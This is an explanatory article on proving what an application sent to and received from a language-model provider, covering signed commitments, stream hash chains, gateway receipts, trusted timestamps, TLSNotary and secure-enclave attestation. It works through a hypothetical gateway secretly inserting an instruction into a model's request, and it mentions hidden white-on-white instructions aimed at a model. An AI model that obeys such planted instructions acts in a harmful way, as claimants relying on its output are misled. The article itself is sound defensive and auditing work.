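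- **top_level_include** covers only the fields the client names.

In the last mode, a gateway could add a field that the client had not listed. AEX narrows this gap by letting the client list fields that its request does not contain. Suppose the developer's software leaves out the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and accepts the provider's default. It can still list the temperature along with the model and the messages, and the commitment then records that the temperature was absent. If a gateway adds a high temperature, which would make the recommendations more erratic, the provider calculates a different commitment from the developer's and the check fails. Fields that the client neither included nor listed remain unprotected.

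An answer that arrives in one piece gets its own commitment, calculated the same way but with a different tag. The signature covers both commitments, so a developer can't pair the request from one claim with the answer from another.

### Answers that arrive in pieces

Many services send an answer a few words at a time, so that the user can start reading before the model has finished. Signing every piece separately would be wasteful, and it wouldn't reveal that a piece was missing. AEX links the pieces in a chain of hashes instead:

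```
H_i      = SHA-256( tag || i || canonical form of piece i )
chain_0  = SHA-256( tag || request commitment || effective request commitment )
chain_i  = SHA-256( chain_(i-1) || H_i )
```

The effective request is the one the service carried out. Its commitment equals the first commitment unless somebody rewrote the request on the way. The chain begins with the request, and each piece changes every later value. The signer signs the last value.

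Suppose the model's advice on a claim arrives in three pieces, "approve", ", not " and "reject", and the provider signs chain_3. If somebody swaps the first and last pieces, the caseworker reads "reject, not approve". But "reject" is now in position 1, and its hash includes its position, so H_1 is different. That changes chain_1, chain_2 and chain_3, so chain_3 no longer matches the signature. If somebody deletes the first two pieces, leaving only "reject", the recipient calculates a chain with one link, which doesn't match either.

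The signature is sent with the last piece of the answer, so cutting off the end removes it. The provider can add checkpoints, which are signatures on the chain so far, to distinguish a broken connection from an answer nobody ever signed. With a checkpoint after the second piece, the developer's software could verify that "approve, not " was genuine and detect that the rest was missing. Without one, it could not verify any of the text. Either way, the caseworker may read the words before the software has checked them, so the software should hold back any automatic decision until the final signature arrives.

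Even harmless changes affect the chain's result. If a gateway merges two pieces into one, the result changes even though the answer's text stays the same.

### Receipts for permitted changes

Some intermediaries are supposed to change what passes through them. For example, a gateway might replace an outdated field name in a request or remove a national insurance number from an answer. AEX allows these changes if the intermediary signs for them.

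For each request, the intermediary signs a receipt with two commitments, one to the request it received and one to the request it passed on. If a second intermediary changes the request again, the first commitment in its receipt must match the last commitment in the previous receipt. The chain must run from the developer's request to the effective request and use the same binding mode and nonce throughout, so that no intermediary can switch to a weaker rule unnoticed.

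Receipts for answers start with the provider, which signs a commitment to its complete original answer. Each intermediary then signs a receipt linking the version it received to the version it delivered. Each receipt also records whether the answer was streamed or whole, because a gateway may collect a streamed answer and deliver it in one piece, and AEX calculates the two commitments differently. AEX does not allow checkpoints once someone has rewritten a stream, because a checkpoint is used to verify the beginning of the provider's own text, which the recipient no longer has.

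These receipts identify who made each change and in what order, but the office can't read the changes from them because they contain hashes. They can carry a label such as "normalize-openai-chat/v1", which suggests that a change was only tidying. Guan acknowledges that the receipts don't prove that a change was correct, reasonable or as small as possible.

### Claim 0613 with a hidden instruction

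Suppose the developer did send the payslips, and the gateway silently added a sentence to the request: "Treat payslips more than 60 days old as missing." The claimant's payslips were 70 days old, so the model reported no proof of income.

If only the gateway signs, its receipt will mislead the office. The gateway calculates the commitment from the request it received, forwards the altered version, and signs the original request together with the answer. In June the developer produces a request that contains the payslips, and it matches the receipt. The match correctly shows that the developer did not remove them. But the office will conclude that the model overlooked the payslips, because no signed record contains the added sentence.

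A signature from the provider would expose the change. The provider calculates its commitment from the request that arrived, including the extra sentence. The developer's software calculates the commitment from the request it sent, detects the mismatch, and can alert the developer on 12 March instead of in June. AEX gives this result its own status, "request_mismatch", to distinguish it from a forged signature or an answer cut short.

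The mismatch shows that something changed between the developer and the provider, but not what. To read the added sentence, the office would need the provider's stored copy, which it could check against the commitment the provider signed. If several intermediaries handled the request, the office would also have to find out which one added the sentence.

The gateway could try to hide the mismatch by replacing the provider's signature with its own, so the developer's software should accept only the provider's key for this purpose. Guan leaves the choice of which keys to accept to the person checking, since anyone can publish a key, trustworthy or not. The office should also check the binding mode, because a receipt that covers only the model's name would be valid whatever the gateway did to the claimant's file.

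If the gateway had declared the change and the developer had accepted it as a permitted editor, the check would succeed. The office would then see from the receipt that the gateway had rewritten the request, and could ask for the wording. Even a change made without malice can matter. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) explains that a gateway may silently drop part of a long exchange that exceeds its own limits, and payslips could be lost this way.

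### What AEX leaves open and how Guan tested it

Guan's AEX scheme would not have revealed the sentence about old payslips if the provider itself had added it, because AEX can't rule out hidden prompts. It also can't identify the model or guarantee an honest signer. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) proposes moving the gateway's signing key into a secure enclave, which would make it harder for the gateway's own staff to sign records of exchanges that never took place.

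Guan has tested AEX on a single computer, using a gateway, two proxies that rewrote requests, and a program that imitated a provider by returning predictable answers instead of running a real language model. All 60 automated tests passed, including tests with altered requests, altered answers and interrupted streams. In 100 timed runs, which covered five kinds of successful exchange, every answer passed verification, and the median time for the check ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The tests show that the scheme can be built and that its calculations are fast, but not that it works between companies over the internet. Guan notes that there are no independent implementations to compare with his.

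Sello's measurements also suggest that computing time will not be the obstacle. On a laptop, Figuera's software took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to check one. Each receipt is 467 bytes, so receipts for the office's 1,040 claims would take up less than half a megabyte. The office could check them all in about a third of a second. These times exclude sending a receipt to an outside log, which can happen after the caseworker has the answer.

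### Trusted timestamps

A time-stamping authority supplies a date that doesn't depend on trusting the gateway or its clock. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The gateway sends the authority only a hash of its receipt. The authority adds a serial number and the time from a trustworthy clock, signs the result with a key it uses for nothing else, and returns it. The signed result doesn't identify who requested it.

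The timestamp proves that the receipt existed by that time. If the gateway writes a receipt in June and dates it 12 March, the timestamping authority's date will still be in June, and the gap will need an explanation. But the timestamp doesn't show how long the receipt had already existed or whether its contents are true, so a false receipt written in March can still get a genuine March timestamp.

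Timestamps also protect old receipts if somebody steals the gateway's key. A thief could backdate receipts, and Chueayen concedes that his format alone cannot distinguish them from genuine ones. A receipt with a timestamp from before the theft is safe, because the thief did not yet have the key. Figuera does the same with the date on which an outside log accepted the receipt. If a service reports a stolen key on 1 May, anyone checking rejects receipts that entered the log on or after that date, whatever dates they bear. Receipts that the thief forged and logged before the service noticed would still pass.

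The authority could also be dishonest or go out of business. Another draft, the IETF's *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), proposes anchoring records in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so that a log's operator doesn't also control the dates of its records.

### A signing gateway on the market

Companies already sell gateways of this kind. ArkForge's *Evidence of what your AI agents sent and received* describes one that hashes each request and response, signs the record, obtains an RFC 3161 timestamp and enters the record in Sigstore Rekor, a public log. ArkForge points out that the signature depends on its own key, so customers must trust the company for that step. They can check the timestamp with the time-stamping authority and the log entry in Rekor.

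To save effort, ArkForge combines the hashes of a batch of records into one hash and has only that hash timestamped and logged. A batch closes after 100 records or ten minutes, and until then only ArkForge vouches for the records in it. The external timestamp may be up to ten minutes later than the call, so it is accurate enough to show whether a call was made in March or June, but it may not show whether a claimant uploaded a document just before or just after the software sent the request.

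ArkForge's *Full Content Index for LLMs* lists the service's other terms. The timestamps come from FreeTSA, a free service, with the certificate companies DigiCert and Sectigo as backups. The timestamps are not "qualified" under eIDAS, the European Union's regulation on electronic signatures and related services, so they lack the legal presumption of accuracy that qualified timestamps have. Going through the gateway typically adds about 200 milliseconds to a call, hundreds of times as long as the hashing and signing in the two prototypes. The office's 1,040 requests exceed the free allowance of 500 a month but fit within the €29-a-month plan. ArkForge keeps its records for one year, so the office would have to save its own copies in case a claimant appeals after that.

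The developer would need to change little in its software. In the example from ArkForge's *The Compliance Officer's Blind Spot* (2026), the developer replaces the provider's web address with ArkForge's and sends the same request, along with its credentials for the provider's service. ArkForge holds those credentials while it makes the call, and it also receives the text of every claimant's file.

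## Using a notary who cannot read the traffic

ArkForge's gateway has to read each claimant's file to hash it, but a notary can witness the same exchange without reading any of it. The notary takes part in the developer's encrypted connection to the provider, holds one part of the key while the connection lasts, and afterwards signs a statement about what the two sides sent. The provider doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the notary.

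The best-documented system for this is TLSNotary, an open-source protocol from a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. It began in 2013, when its founders hoped it would help free Bitcoin from harassment by banks (TLSNotary, 2025). The lab rebuilt it in 2022 and has archived the older versions because of a security flaw, according to TLSNotary's *Introduction*. Similar protocols are called "zkTLS" and "web proofs". "Zk" stands for zero-knowledge, a kind of proof that shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

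### Why the developer can't prove a session alone

In June the developer could give the office a recording of its March session with the provider, including the encrypted bytes and the key to decrypt them. The recording would not prove what the provider answered, because both ends of a TLS connection hold the same key. TLS attaches a checksum to each message, and anyone with the key can calculate it. As TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, the developer could therefore change the answer and calculate a matching checksum. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* compares such a recording to a screenshot of a bank balance, which its owner could have edited.

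When a connection opens, the provider's server signs only its part of the key exchange. The office could use that signature to check that somebody had contacted the server, but not what either side sent afterwards.

### Splitting the key

TLSNotary prevents forgery by ensuring that the developer doesn't have the whole session key until the session is over. The developer's software still connects directly to the provider, but it needs the notary's help with every step that uses the key.

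In ordinary TLS, each end picks a secret number, sends the other a public value based on it, and combines its own secret with the public value it receives. Both ends arrive at the same secret. With TLSNotary, the developer and the notary together act as one end. In a toy example, the public starting number is 5, and the secret numbers are 3 for the developer, 4 for the notary and 6 for the provider.

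1. The developer calculates 3 × 5 = 15 and the notary calculates 4 × 5 = 20. The notary sends 20 to the developer, who adds the two and sends 35 to the provider.
2. The provider calculates 6 × 35 = 210, which is the shared secret. It also sends out its own public value, 6 × 5 = 30.
3. The developer calculates 3 × 30 = 90 and the notary calculates 4 × 30 = 120. Their results add up to 210, but neither has seen the other's.

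The provider now has the whole secret and can't tell from the exchange that two parties are at the other end. In the toy version, anyone could recover the developer's secret by dividing 15 by 5. Real TLS uses points on an elliptic curve, and there is no known practical way to do the equivalent division with them.

The curve also complicates the last step, because the shared secret is the horizontal coordinate of the sum of two points. If the developer's point is (x₁, y₁) and the notary's is (x₂, y₂), the secret is

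```
((y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁))² − x₁ − x₂
```

and calculating it seems to require both points. TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*, which documents an earlier version, describes a way around this. One procedure turns two private numbers that add up to a value into two private numbers that multiply to the same value, and another procedure does the reverse. The parties apply the first to the top and the bottom of the fraction. Each can then divide and square its own factors in private. The second procedure turns the results back into a sum, and each party subtracts its own x. As TLSNotary's *Key Exchange* puts it, the two end up with "additive shares" of the secret, so neither can send or receive messages alone.

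They derive the session keys from these shares by secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties calculate a result from private inputs without showing them to each other. One of TLSNotary's main tools for MPC is the garbled circuit. One party writes the calculation as a network of logic gates and encrypts every value that could occur in it. The other party receives keys only for the actual inputs, so it can run the calculation without being able to read the intermediate values.

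### From the request to the signed statement

To send the request for claim 0613, the developer enters the text into the joint calculation, and both parties enter their shares of the key. The calculation produces the encrypted request, which the developer's software sends to the provider. When the encrypted answer arrives, the two parties decrypt it together. In the earlier version, the developer adds a random mask to this calculation so that the notary sees only scrambled output, then removes the mask in private.

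The notary keeps its share of the key until the exchange is over and it has recorded the encrypted bytes. In the earlier version, it then gives the share to the developer, who can check that the notary behaved honestly. The developer could then encrypt any answer and give it a correct checksum, but the notary already has the encrypted original.

The developer commits to the text of the request and the answer, and proves to the notary that these commitments match the encrypted bytes. The developer also commits to the data that identify the server. The notary signs all the commitments without learning the text or the server's identity. According to TLSNotary, the notary sees only the time of the session, the lengths of the messages, the number of round trips and the type of encryption. But a notary who knew the format of a one-word answer might be able to guess the answer from its length, because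 "approve" is one letter longer than "reject".

In June the developer gives the office the signed statement, the text and the server's details. The office then runs the checks listed in TLSNotary's *Verification*, confirming that the text and the server's details match the commitments the notary signed and that the server belongs to the provider. The developer can hide chosen parts of the text, such as its secret login credential for the provider's service.

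If the developer's software cut the payslips from the file, the notarised request won't contain them, and the developer can't add them later. The notarised answer also shows that the response identifier, token counts and stop reason came from the provider's server, which the developer's own log could not show.

This works only if the notarised connection runs to the provider. In the benefits case the developer connects to a gateway, and a notary on that connection could attest only to what the gateway's server sent. The developer could bypass the gateway, or the gateway could have its own connection to the provider notarised. The second arrangement would expose the hidden sentence about old payslips, which the gateway's receipt did not show, because the notarised request is the one the gateway sent to the provider. But the office would have to insist on reading the whole request, or the gateway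 could withhold the part containing the sentence.

### Proxy mode

Joint computation is slow because the developer and the notary have to exchange a lot of data. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster alternative, in which the notary opens the connection to the provider and forwards the encrypted traffic between the provider and the developer. The developer holds the whole session key, as in ordinary TLS. The notary keeps a copy of everything it forwards but can't decrypt it.

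After the session, the developer has to prove that its key belongs to the traffic the notary recorded. The proof has three steps, which TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* sets out:

1. The developer proves in zero knowledge that it has a master secret from which the session keys follow by TLS's standard formula.
2. Each side closes the opening handshake with a "Finished" message, which contains a value calculated from the master secret and the handshake so far. The proof shows that the recorded messages, once decrypted, contain the right values. Only someone who took part in this handshake could produce them.
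3. The notary recalculates the checksum on every piece of the provider's answer, using a value that the developer proves to be derived from the same keys, and compares the results with the checksums it recorded.

A developer who wants to turn "reject" into "approve" is too late by this stage, because the notary already has the encrypted answer.

The weak point is the network between the notary and the provider. An attacker who can redirect the notary's connection, for example by corrupting the system that translates web names into network addresses, can substitute a false server for the provider's. A dishonest developer that did this could let the genuine handshake through and then replace the provider's answer with its own, correctly encrypted, because it knows the whole key in this mode. Joint computation prevents this attack because the developer has only its share of the key during the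 session.

In proxy mode, the notary also learns which provider the developer is using, and the provider sees the notary's network address instead of the developer's. Many websites block requests from data centres to keep out bots, but this should be less of a problem with a model provider, whose customers mostly send requests from servers.

In benchmarks published in May, TLSNotary (2026) found proxy mode roughly ten times as fast on real connections. It still recommends joint computation for legal attestations and other high-stakes uses, which would include evidence for a benefit appeal. Companies with rival systems differ on how much the extra protection matters. Primus offers customers both modes, according to its *Overview of zkTLS*, while Reclaim Protocol argues for the proxy in a post titled *Proxying Is Enough*.

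### Whom the proof convinces

The office could witness the sessions itself instead of using a notary. It would run the witness's software while the developer sent its requests, and the cryptography would protect it from a lying developer without requiring it to trust anyone else.

The claimant would have no reason to accept the result. The office and the developer together hold both shares of the key, so they could open a genuine connection to the provider and then forge whatever answer suited them. The office knows it didn't do this, but the claimant and a tribunal don't. Cryptographers call this a designated-verifier protocol, because the proof convinces only the party that took part in the session. According to TLSNotary, every zkTLS protocol today is of this kind.

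Everyone else has to trust the notary as a witness. Thousands of people can check the notary's signature years later, but it proves only that this notary vouched for the session. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the text matches what the notary signed, but not that the notary was honest. Requiring signatures from several independent notaries makes collusion harder. The office and the claimant would therefore need to agree on a notary, ideally before any claim was in dispute.

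The notary would also need to be online for every request. Nobody can witness a session after it has ended, because the developer could have made up the transcript by then, and no later calculation can tell a real transcript from an invented one. If the developer repeats the request for claim 0613 in June with a notary present, the notary can vouch only for the June session. The contract should therefore specify whether the developer must wait when the notary is unavailable or may proceed without a witness.

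### What the proof leaves to the provider

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applies notaries to AI agents. It aims to protect people who rely on an agent from the company that runs the agent's software. That company, which in the benefits case is the application developer, could swap the model, change the model's answers or write answers itself. The paper assumes that the provider behaves correctly.

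That assumption is necessary because a notarised session proves only that the provider's server sent the answer. The notary's statement would be just as valid if the provider had swapped the model, added its own instructions or deliberately weakened the answer.

VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) adds a public identity document for each agent. The document lists the model, the provider's web address and the notary's key, and includes a hash of the program that turns input into a request. If the developer published both the document and the program, the office with the payslips could run the program on its own copy of the claimant's file and compare the result with the notarised request. It would then see whether the developer had followed its declared procedure, and whether that procedure cut off the end of long files.

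A developer could still withhold the record of a session it didn't like, or run claim 0613 three times and present only one answer. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that someone could present an old proof as new.

### How much delay a notary adds

Grigor and colleagues ran their timing tests on machines in Google's cloud, sending 500-byte requests that each produced a 1 KB answer. They compared a direct connection to the provider, a connection through a proxy that runs in a secure enclave, reads the traffic and attests to it, and a connection using TLSNotary's joint computation. They also timed a notarised message that was the 32nd in its conversation. The figures in brackets are multiples of the direct time.

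| Model | Direct | Enclave proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s (1.5×) | 7.30 s (3.4×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s (1.4×) | 6.61 s (3.7×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s (1.2×) | 8.86 s (1.9×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s (1.8×) | 5.94 s (7.9×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s (1.8×) | 6.03 s (6.7×) |

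Later messages take longer because the software sends the whole conversation again each time, so the joint calculation has more text to encrypt.

Grigor and colleagues summarise the slowdown as "typically below 3×". This is true of every first message in the table, but by the 32nd message the slowdown ranges from about 1.9× to 7.9× and exceeds 3× for four of the five models. The figures for the 32nd message are probably somewhat too high, because they compare a long notarised request with a short direct one. The average slowdown over a whole conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5 is also below 3×, since the 32 notarised messages took 136 seconds in total and 32 direct calls at 1.80 seconds each would take 58.

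The notary's delay is better measured in seconds than as a multiple of the normal response time. It added between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds to the first message and between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds to the 32nd, with little difference between models, because the delay depends mainly on the length of the text. The delay is proportionally largest for a small, fast model and would matter less for one that takes a minute to answer. Mathematical proofs of the model's own computation, by contrast, require more computation as the model grows.

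A single notarised channel for a six-message conversation took about 9.8 seconds to prepare, and that design could not go much beyond six messages. To get the results above, the researchers instead opened a new channel for each message and prepared the next one while the model was still answering, which cut the initial wait to about 1.5 seconds.

Running the notary inside a secure enclave, to make it harder for the notary's operator to cheat, increased the total time for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds, and the notary still couldn't read the text.

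Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that attaches proof to each of its decisions. It fetches public market prices through an enclave proxy, since they are not secret, and sends its requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 through a notary. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average with the notary and 4.2 with the enclave proxy. The team accepted the extra 1.6 seconds to keep the agent's instructions and credentials secret.

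### Size limits and data traffic

The public notary in these tests accepted at most 4 KB of outgoing data and 16 KB of incoming data per session. The outgoing limit is little more than a page of text, including the instructions and technical headers. The request for claim 0613 had 6,212 tokens, or roughly 25 KB at four characters per token, which is about six times the limit. Conversations also reach the limit quickly, because each new request repeats the earlier messages and their answers. With the short messages used in the tests, the fourth request would come to about 5 KB. The public notary is therefore suitable for short, self-contained questions, but not for case files, long documents or lengthy conversations.

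The notaries that Grigor and colleagues hosted themselves allowed 64 KB in each direction, which is enough for claim 0613. The request is about as long as the 17th message in their test conversation, so on a similar network a notary might delay the answer by roughly three seconds, which a caseworker could tolerate. But if the developer hosts the notary, the log is self-reported again. The office would have to either run the notary itself, which would leave the claimant unconvinced, or pay an independent organisation to run it.

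The network may be a bigger obstacle. TLSNotary expected a protocol upgrade planned for 2025 to bring the developer's upload to about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for every kilobyte sent to the provider and 40 KB for every kilobyte received. On those figures, claim 0613 would require an upload of about 275 MB. If the other claims are similar, notarising the month's 1,040 requests, which contain about 26 MB of text, would require about 286 GB. The test machines had connections of around 5 gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, the upload for claim 0613 would take 22 seconds, although some of it can happen before the caseworker presses the button.

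### Release status and TLS 1.3

TLSNotary is still a test release. In November 2025 its code repository carried a warning that it "should not be used in production". The project published Beta 1 on 14 November 2026 and says it is working "toward general availability". PSE's May 2026 roadmap, *TLSNotary*, had scheduled version 1.0 for the second half of the year.

The protocol supports TLS 1.2 but not the newer TLS 1.3. In May the roadmap listed work on 1.3 as paused. This is not a problem as long as providers accept both versions, and TLSNotary describes 1.2 as almost universally deployed. But if a provider switched off TLS 1.2, the developer could no longer notarise its requests to that provider, and the office would have no control over that decision.

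Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, was a prominent user of zkTLS, which it used to verify customers' payments. By June 2026 it had moved this work into secure enclaves in Amazon's cloud, which cut verification time from about thirty seconds to less than one. TLSNotary, which acknowledges that it isn't neutral, objects that the privacy of Peer's customers now depends on a chip and the company that vouches for it.

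## Running the recorder inside secure hardware

A gateway can record claimants' files without letting its staff read them if the recording program runs in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor. The hardware blocks the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from accessing the enclave's memory, even when someone logs in as an administrator. The program inside can decrypt a request, hash it and sign a receipt, while the company that runs the gateway handles only encrypted text.

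This would be worthless if the company could choose the program in secret, because it could load one that copies every file or one that adds a sentence about old payslips. The developer's software therefore needs proof of which program is running before it sends anything. Remote attestation provides that proof in a statement signed by the hardware.

### From published code to a signed measurement

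Suppose the gateway company publishes the code of its recording program.

1. An inspector working for the office reads the code, compiles it and hashes the result. The hash is 7a3f…c210.
2. The gateway company loads the program into an enclave on its server. The hardware hashes exactly what it has loaded. This hash is the measurement.
3. The developer's software sends the enclave a random number. The hardware signs a statement containing that number, the measurement and the public keys that the program has just created inside the enclave.
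4. The developer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. It checks that the random number is its own, since somebody could otherwise present an old statement, and compares the measurement with 7a3f…c210.
5. If everything matches, the software encrypts the request for claim 0613 so that only the program in the enclave can read it. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

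If the gateway's staff add one line to the program, the measurement changes and the claimant's file stays on the developer's servers. The staff can't sign a false measurement, because the signature depends on keys that the chip maker burns into the hardware at the factory. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains this for a test system with an AMD processor and an Nvidia AI chip.

| Step | Whom the office has to trust | What that party could do wrong |
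|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | The inspector | Overlook a line that copies files |
| Compiling the code | Whoever compiles it | Add something that isn't in the published code |
| Measuring and signing | The chip maker, or a cloud company that builds its own enclave system | Sign a false measurement or lose control of its keys |
| Comparing the measurement | The developer | Skip the comparison |

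The gateway company is absent from the table because the check is meant to work even if its staff are dishonest. The office can also rely less on the developer by asking for a copy of the signed statement from March. The statement contains the key the program uses to sign its receipts, so the office can verify in June that the receipt for claim 0613 came from the approved program. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that some services keep these statements in public logs so that auditors can check later what ran on a given day.

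Some enclave gateways let the customer verify them only after the answer has arrived. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that an unapproved program would already have read the request. In their own gateway, AEGIS, a small program on the customer's side sends the request only after the check succeeds.

### A gateway that forwards what it can't read

In Wang and Tian's design, the gateway operator's ordinary systems check the customer's login and quota, forward encrypted messages and store the records. Only the program in the enclave can decrypt a request. It chooses a provider, opens its own encrypted connection to that provider, encrypts each piece of the answer for the developer as it arrives, and signs a closing record. The operator publishes a list of available program versions and can withdraw one, but it can't impose a new version because the developer's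 software keeps its own list of the versions it accepts.

The developer also sends rules with its requests. It might permit model-a, and model-b only if model-a times out. The program takes only the routes that both these rules and the operator's allow. Because the rules arrive as data, the operator can change its prices or providers without changing the program and having it inspected again.

The closing record lists every attempt to reach a provider and how each one ended. It also contains the provider's token counts, the resulting charge, and hashes of the request, the rules and the complete answer. The developer's software recalculates the hashes and the charge from its own copies. In one test, Wang and Tian deleted a failed first attempt from a record, so that the request seemed to have gone straight to the backup provider. The checking software rejected the altered record.

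Staff at this gateway could not have added the sentence about old payslips to claim 0613 without changing the program, and the developer's software would then have refused to connect. The provider could still have added the sentence, since the provider is outside the enclave, and the record identifies the model only by the provider's name for it.

The operator still controls the network around the enclave, so it can delay, drop, replay or reorder messages. Replayed and reordered messages fail the developer's checks because each message belongs to one position in one session. But if the operator delays the connection to model-a until it times out, the program will switch to model-b, which may be cheaper for the operator, without breaking any rule. The record would list each timeout, so 300 in a month would be a reason to investigate.

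The operator can also withhold the closing record. Wang and Tian advise waiting for it before doing anything irreversible, as with the final signature in AEX.

The protocol doesn't prevent the operator from deleting 40 stored records, and Wang and Tian state that it doesn't guarantee a complete log. The protocol wouldn't help the office explain the gap unless the developer had kept its own copies.

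Even with encryption, the operator can see the size and timing of each message. Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can use these to partly reconstruct an answer that arrives word by word. The closing record can also reveal a short answer, because an operator who knows the format can hash "approve" and "reject" and see which hash matches.

Wang and Tian sent 30 live requests through a prototype in Amazon's enclaves, and all 30 returned a complete answer and a valid record. Each request allowed only one provider and model, so they tested the backup rules only with simulated providers. Checking the attestation took less than 5 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and the software has to do it only once per session. Xie and colleagues found that AEGIS added about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 52 milliseconds to a one-megabyte request. The delay for the 25 KB request for claim 0613 would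 be near the bottom of that range, whereas a notary might add about three seconds.

### Enclaves inside the provider

A provider can use the same technique in its own systems, which a gateway's enclave does not protect. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design for this.

Two of Anthropic's servers need a readable version of each request. One turns the prompt into tokens and handles most of the surrounding logic, and the other runs the model. The design concentrates on the second server, where a small program called the loader decrypts the prompt, passes it to the AI chips and encrypts the answer. The rest of that server handles only encrypted data, so engineers can change it often without exposing the text. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build system has signed.

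A keyserver holds the decryption keys and releases them only after checking an attestation from the loader. An altered loader gets no keys and can't read the prompts. The keyserver makes the decision that the developer's software makes in Wang and Tian's gateway. If Anthropic runs the keyserver, its customers have to trust the company to enforce its own rules. Anthropic says it is exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run independent keyservers.

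Anthropic designed the system to protect its model weights from theft and its customers' data from exposure, not to settle disputes. The loader would also have to sign records before the office could use it for claim 0613. Even then, the server that prepares the prompt could add an instruction before the prompt reaches the loader. The loader's measurement alone also wouldn't identify the model, because the same loader can run many models.

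In June 2025 Anthropic called this early research. The techniques for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established, so Anthropic still relied on its computing providers for physical security.

Other companies have since started to offer or test enclaves. Cohere, a Canadian provider, says that neither it nor the cloud companies can read requests to its Model Vault service. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log or export data. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to Miller. These services are built for privacy, and a program that provably keeps no log would help the office in June only if it also signed receipts for the customer to keep.

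### A signed bundle for grant applicants

An enclave can also produce evidence for people who challenge a decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use a model to score grant applications before a human panel decides. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rules secret so that applicants don't tailor their applications to the model. But a rejected applicant needs some assurance that the agency applied the rules it had adopted.

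The agency first hashes the application as submitted. It then converts the file to plain text, removes hidden material such as white-on-white instructions to the model, notes anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned text. The enclave loads the model, the scoring rules and the prompt, and the hardware includes all three in its measurement. After the model scores the application, the enclave signs a bundle containing the hashes, the attestation, a timestamp from an outside authority and the scores.

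When the agency adopts a model and rules, it also publishes a signed list of their hashes. With that list, the bundle, the chip maker's certificates and the original file, an applicant can check that:

- genuine hardware signed the attestation;
- the enclave loaded the approved model, scoring rules and prompt;
- nobody has changed the scores since the enclave signed them;
- the agency started from the file that the applicant submitted;
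- a trusted authority timestamped the bundle before the dispute began.

If the benefits office had used this design, the claimant could hash the uploaded file and compare the result with the hash in the bundle. A match would show that the office's system had received the payslips, but not that the model had, because the conversion to text happens outside the enclave and could have cut them off. To check that, someone would have to convert the original again by the declared method and compare the text's hash with the one in the bundle, which Bicakci expects an independent auditor to do. The bundle also contains a hash of the model's full input, but only someone allowed to see the secret scoring rules can recalculate it.

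A biased model would pass all five checks if the agency had approved it. The agency would have a conflict of interest if it kept the list of approved hashes, so Bicakci would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a group of institutions to keep it. The paper does not test the system or give figures for its speed or cost.

### Weaknesses of secure hardware

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is harmless, so somebody competent has to read it. Xie and colleagues made this easier by leaving logins, billing and account selection outside the enclave. Their core program has 851 lines. A broader count gives 1,236, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. The researchers planted ten faults in the program and asked two AI coding tools to find them. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in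 the clean version. An office without programmers could run a check like this. But the researchers don't claim that it would catch every fault, and the enclave also contains a toolkit and a base system that they didn't count.

Larger systems need far more work. Meta uses enclaves to summarise private WhatsApp messages, and the security company Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing the system before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes some of them. The system loaded certain settings after the hardware had taken the measurement, so a malicious insider could have changed what the program did without invalidating the attestation. The attestations also lacked a fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into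 one enclave could have reused its attestation indefinitely.

Meta fixed both problems. It resolved 16 issues fully and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concludes that these were errors in building the system rather than flaws in the idea of enclaves, but it expects other companies to repeat them. The faulty version still exists after a repair, and the hardware will still sign its measurement. The developer's software therefore has to remove that measurement from its list of accepted ones, or a dishonest gateway could run the old program.

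The compiled program needs checking too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that a company that compiles the program alone could add something that isn't in the published code. One remedy is for each party to compile the code and compare the results. This works only if the same code produces exactly the same file every time, which Meta had not fully achieved when Trail of Bits published its account.

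Each of these designs also depends on the company that makes its hardware. Anyone who obtained the company's signing keys could forge attestations for enclaves that never existed. The company can also discontinue a product. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will stop building SGX, one of its two enclave technologies, into new server chips after the coming generation, but will support existing machines into the early 2030s. Bicakci suggests using hardware from more than one maker for important decisions, so that the result doesn't depend on a single company's keys. The office would then have to pay for two systems and have both inspected.

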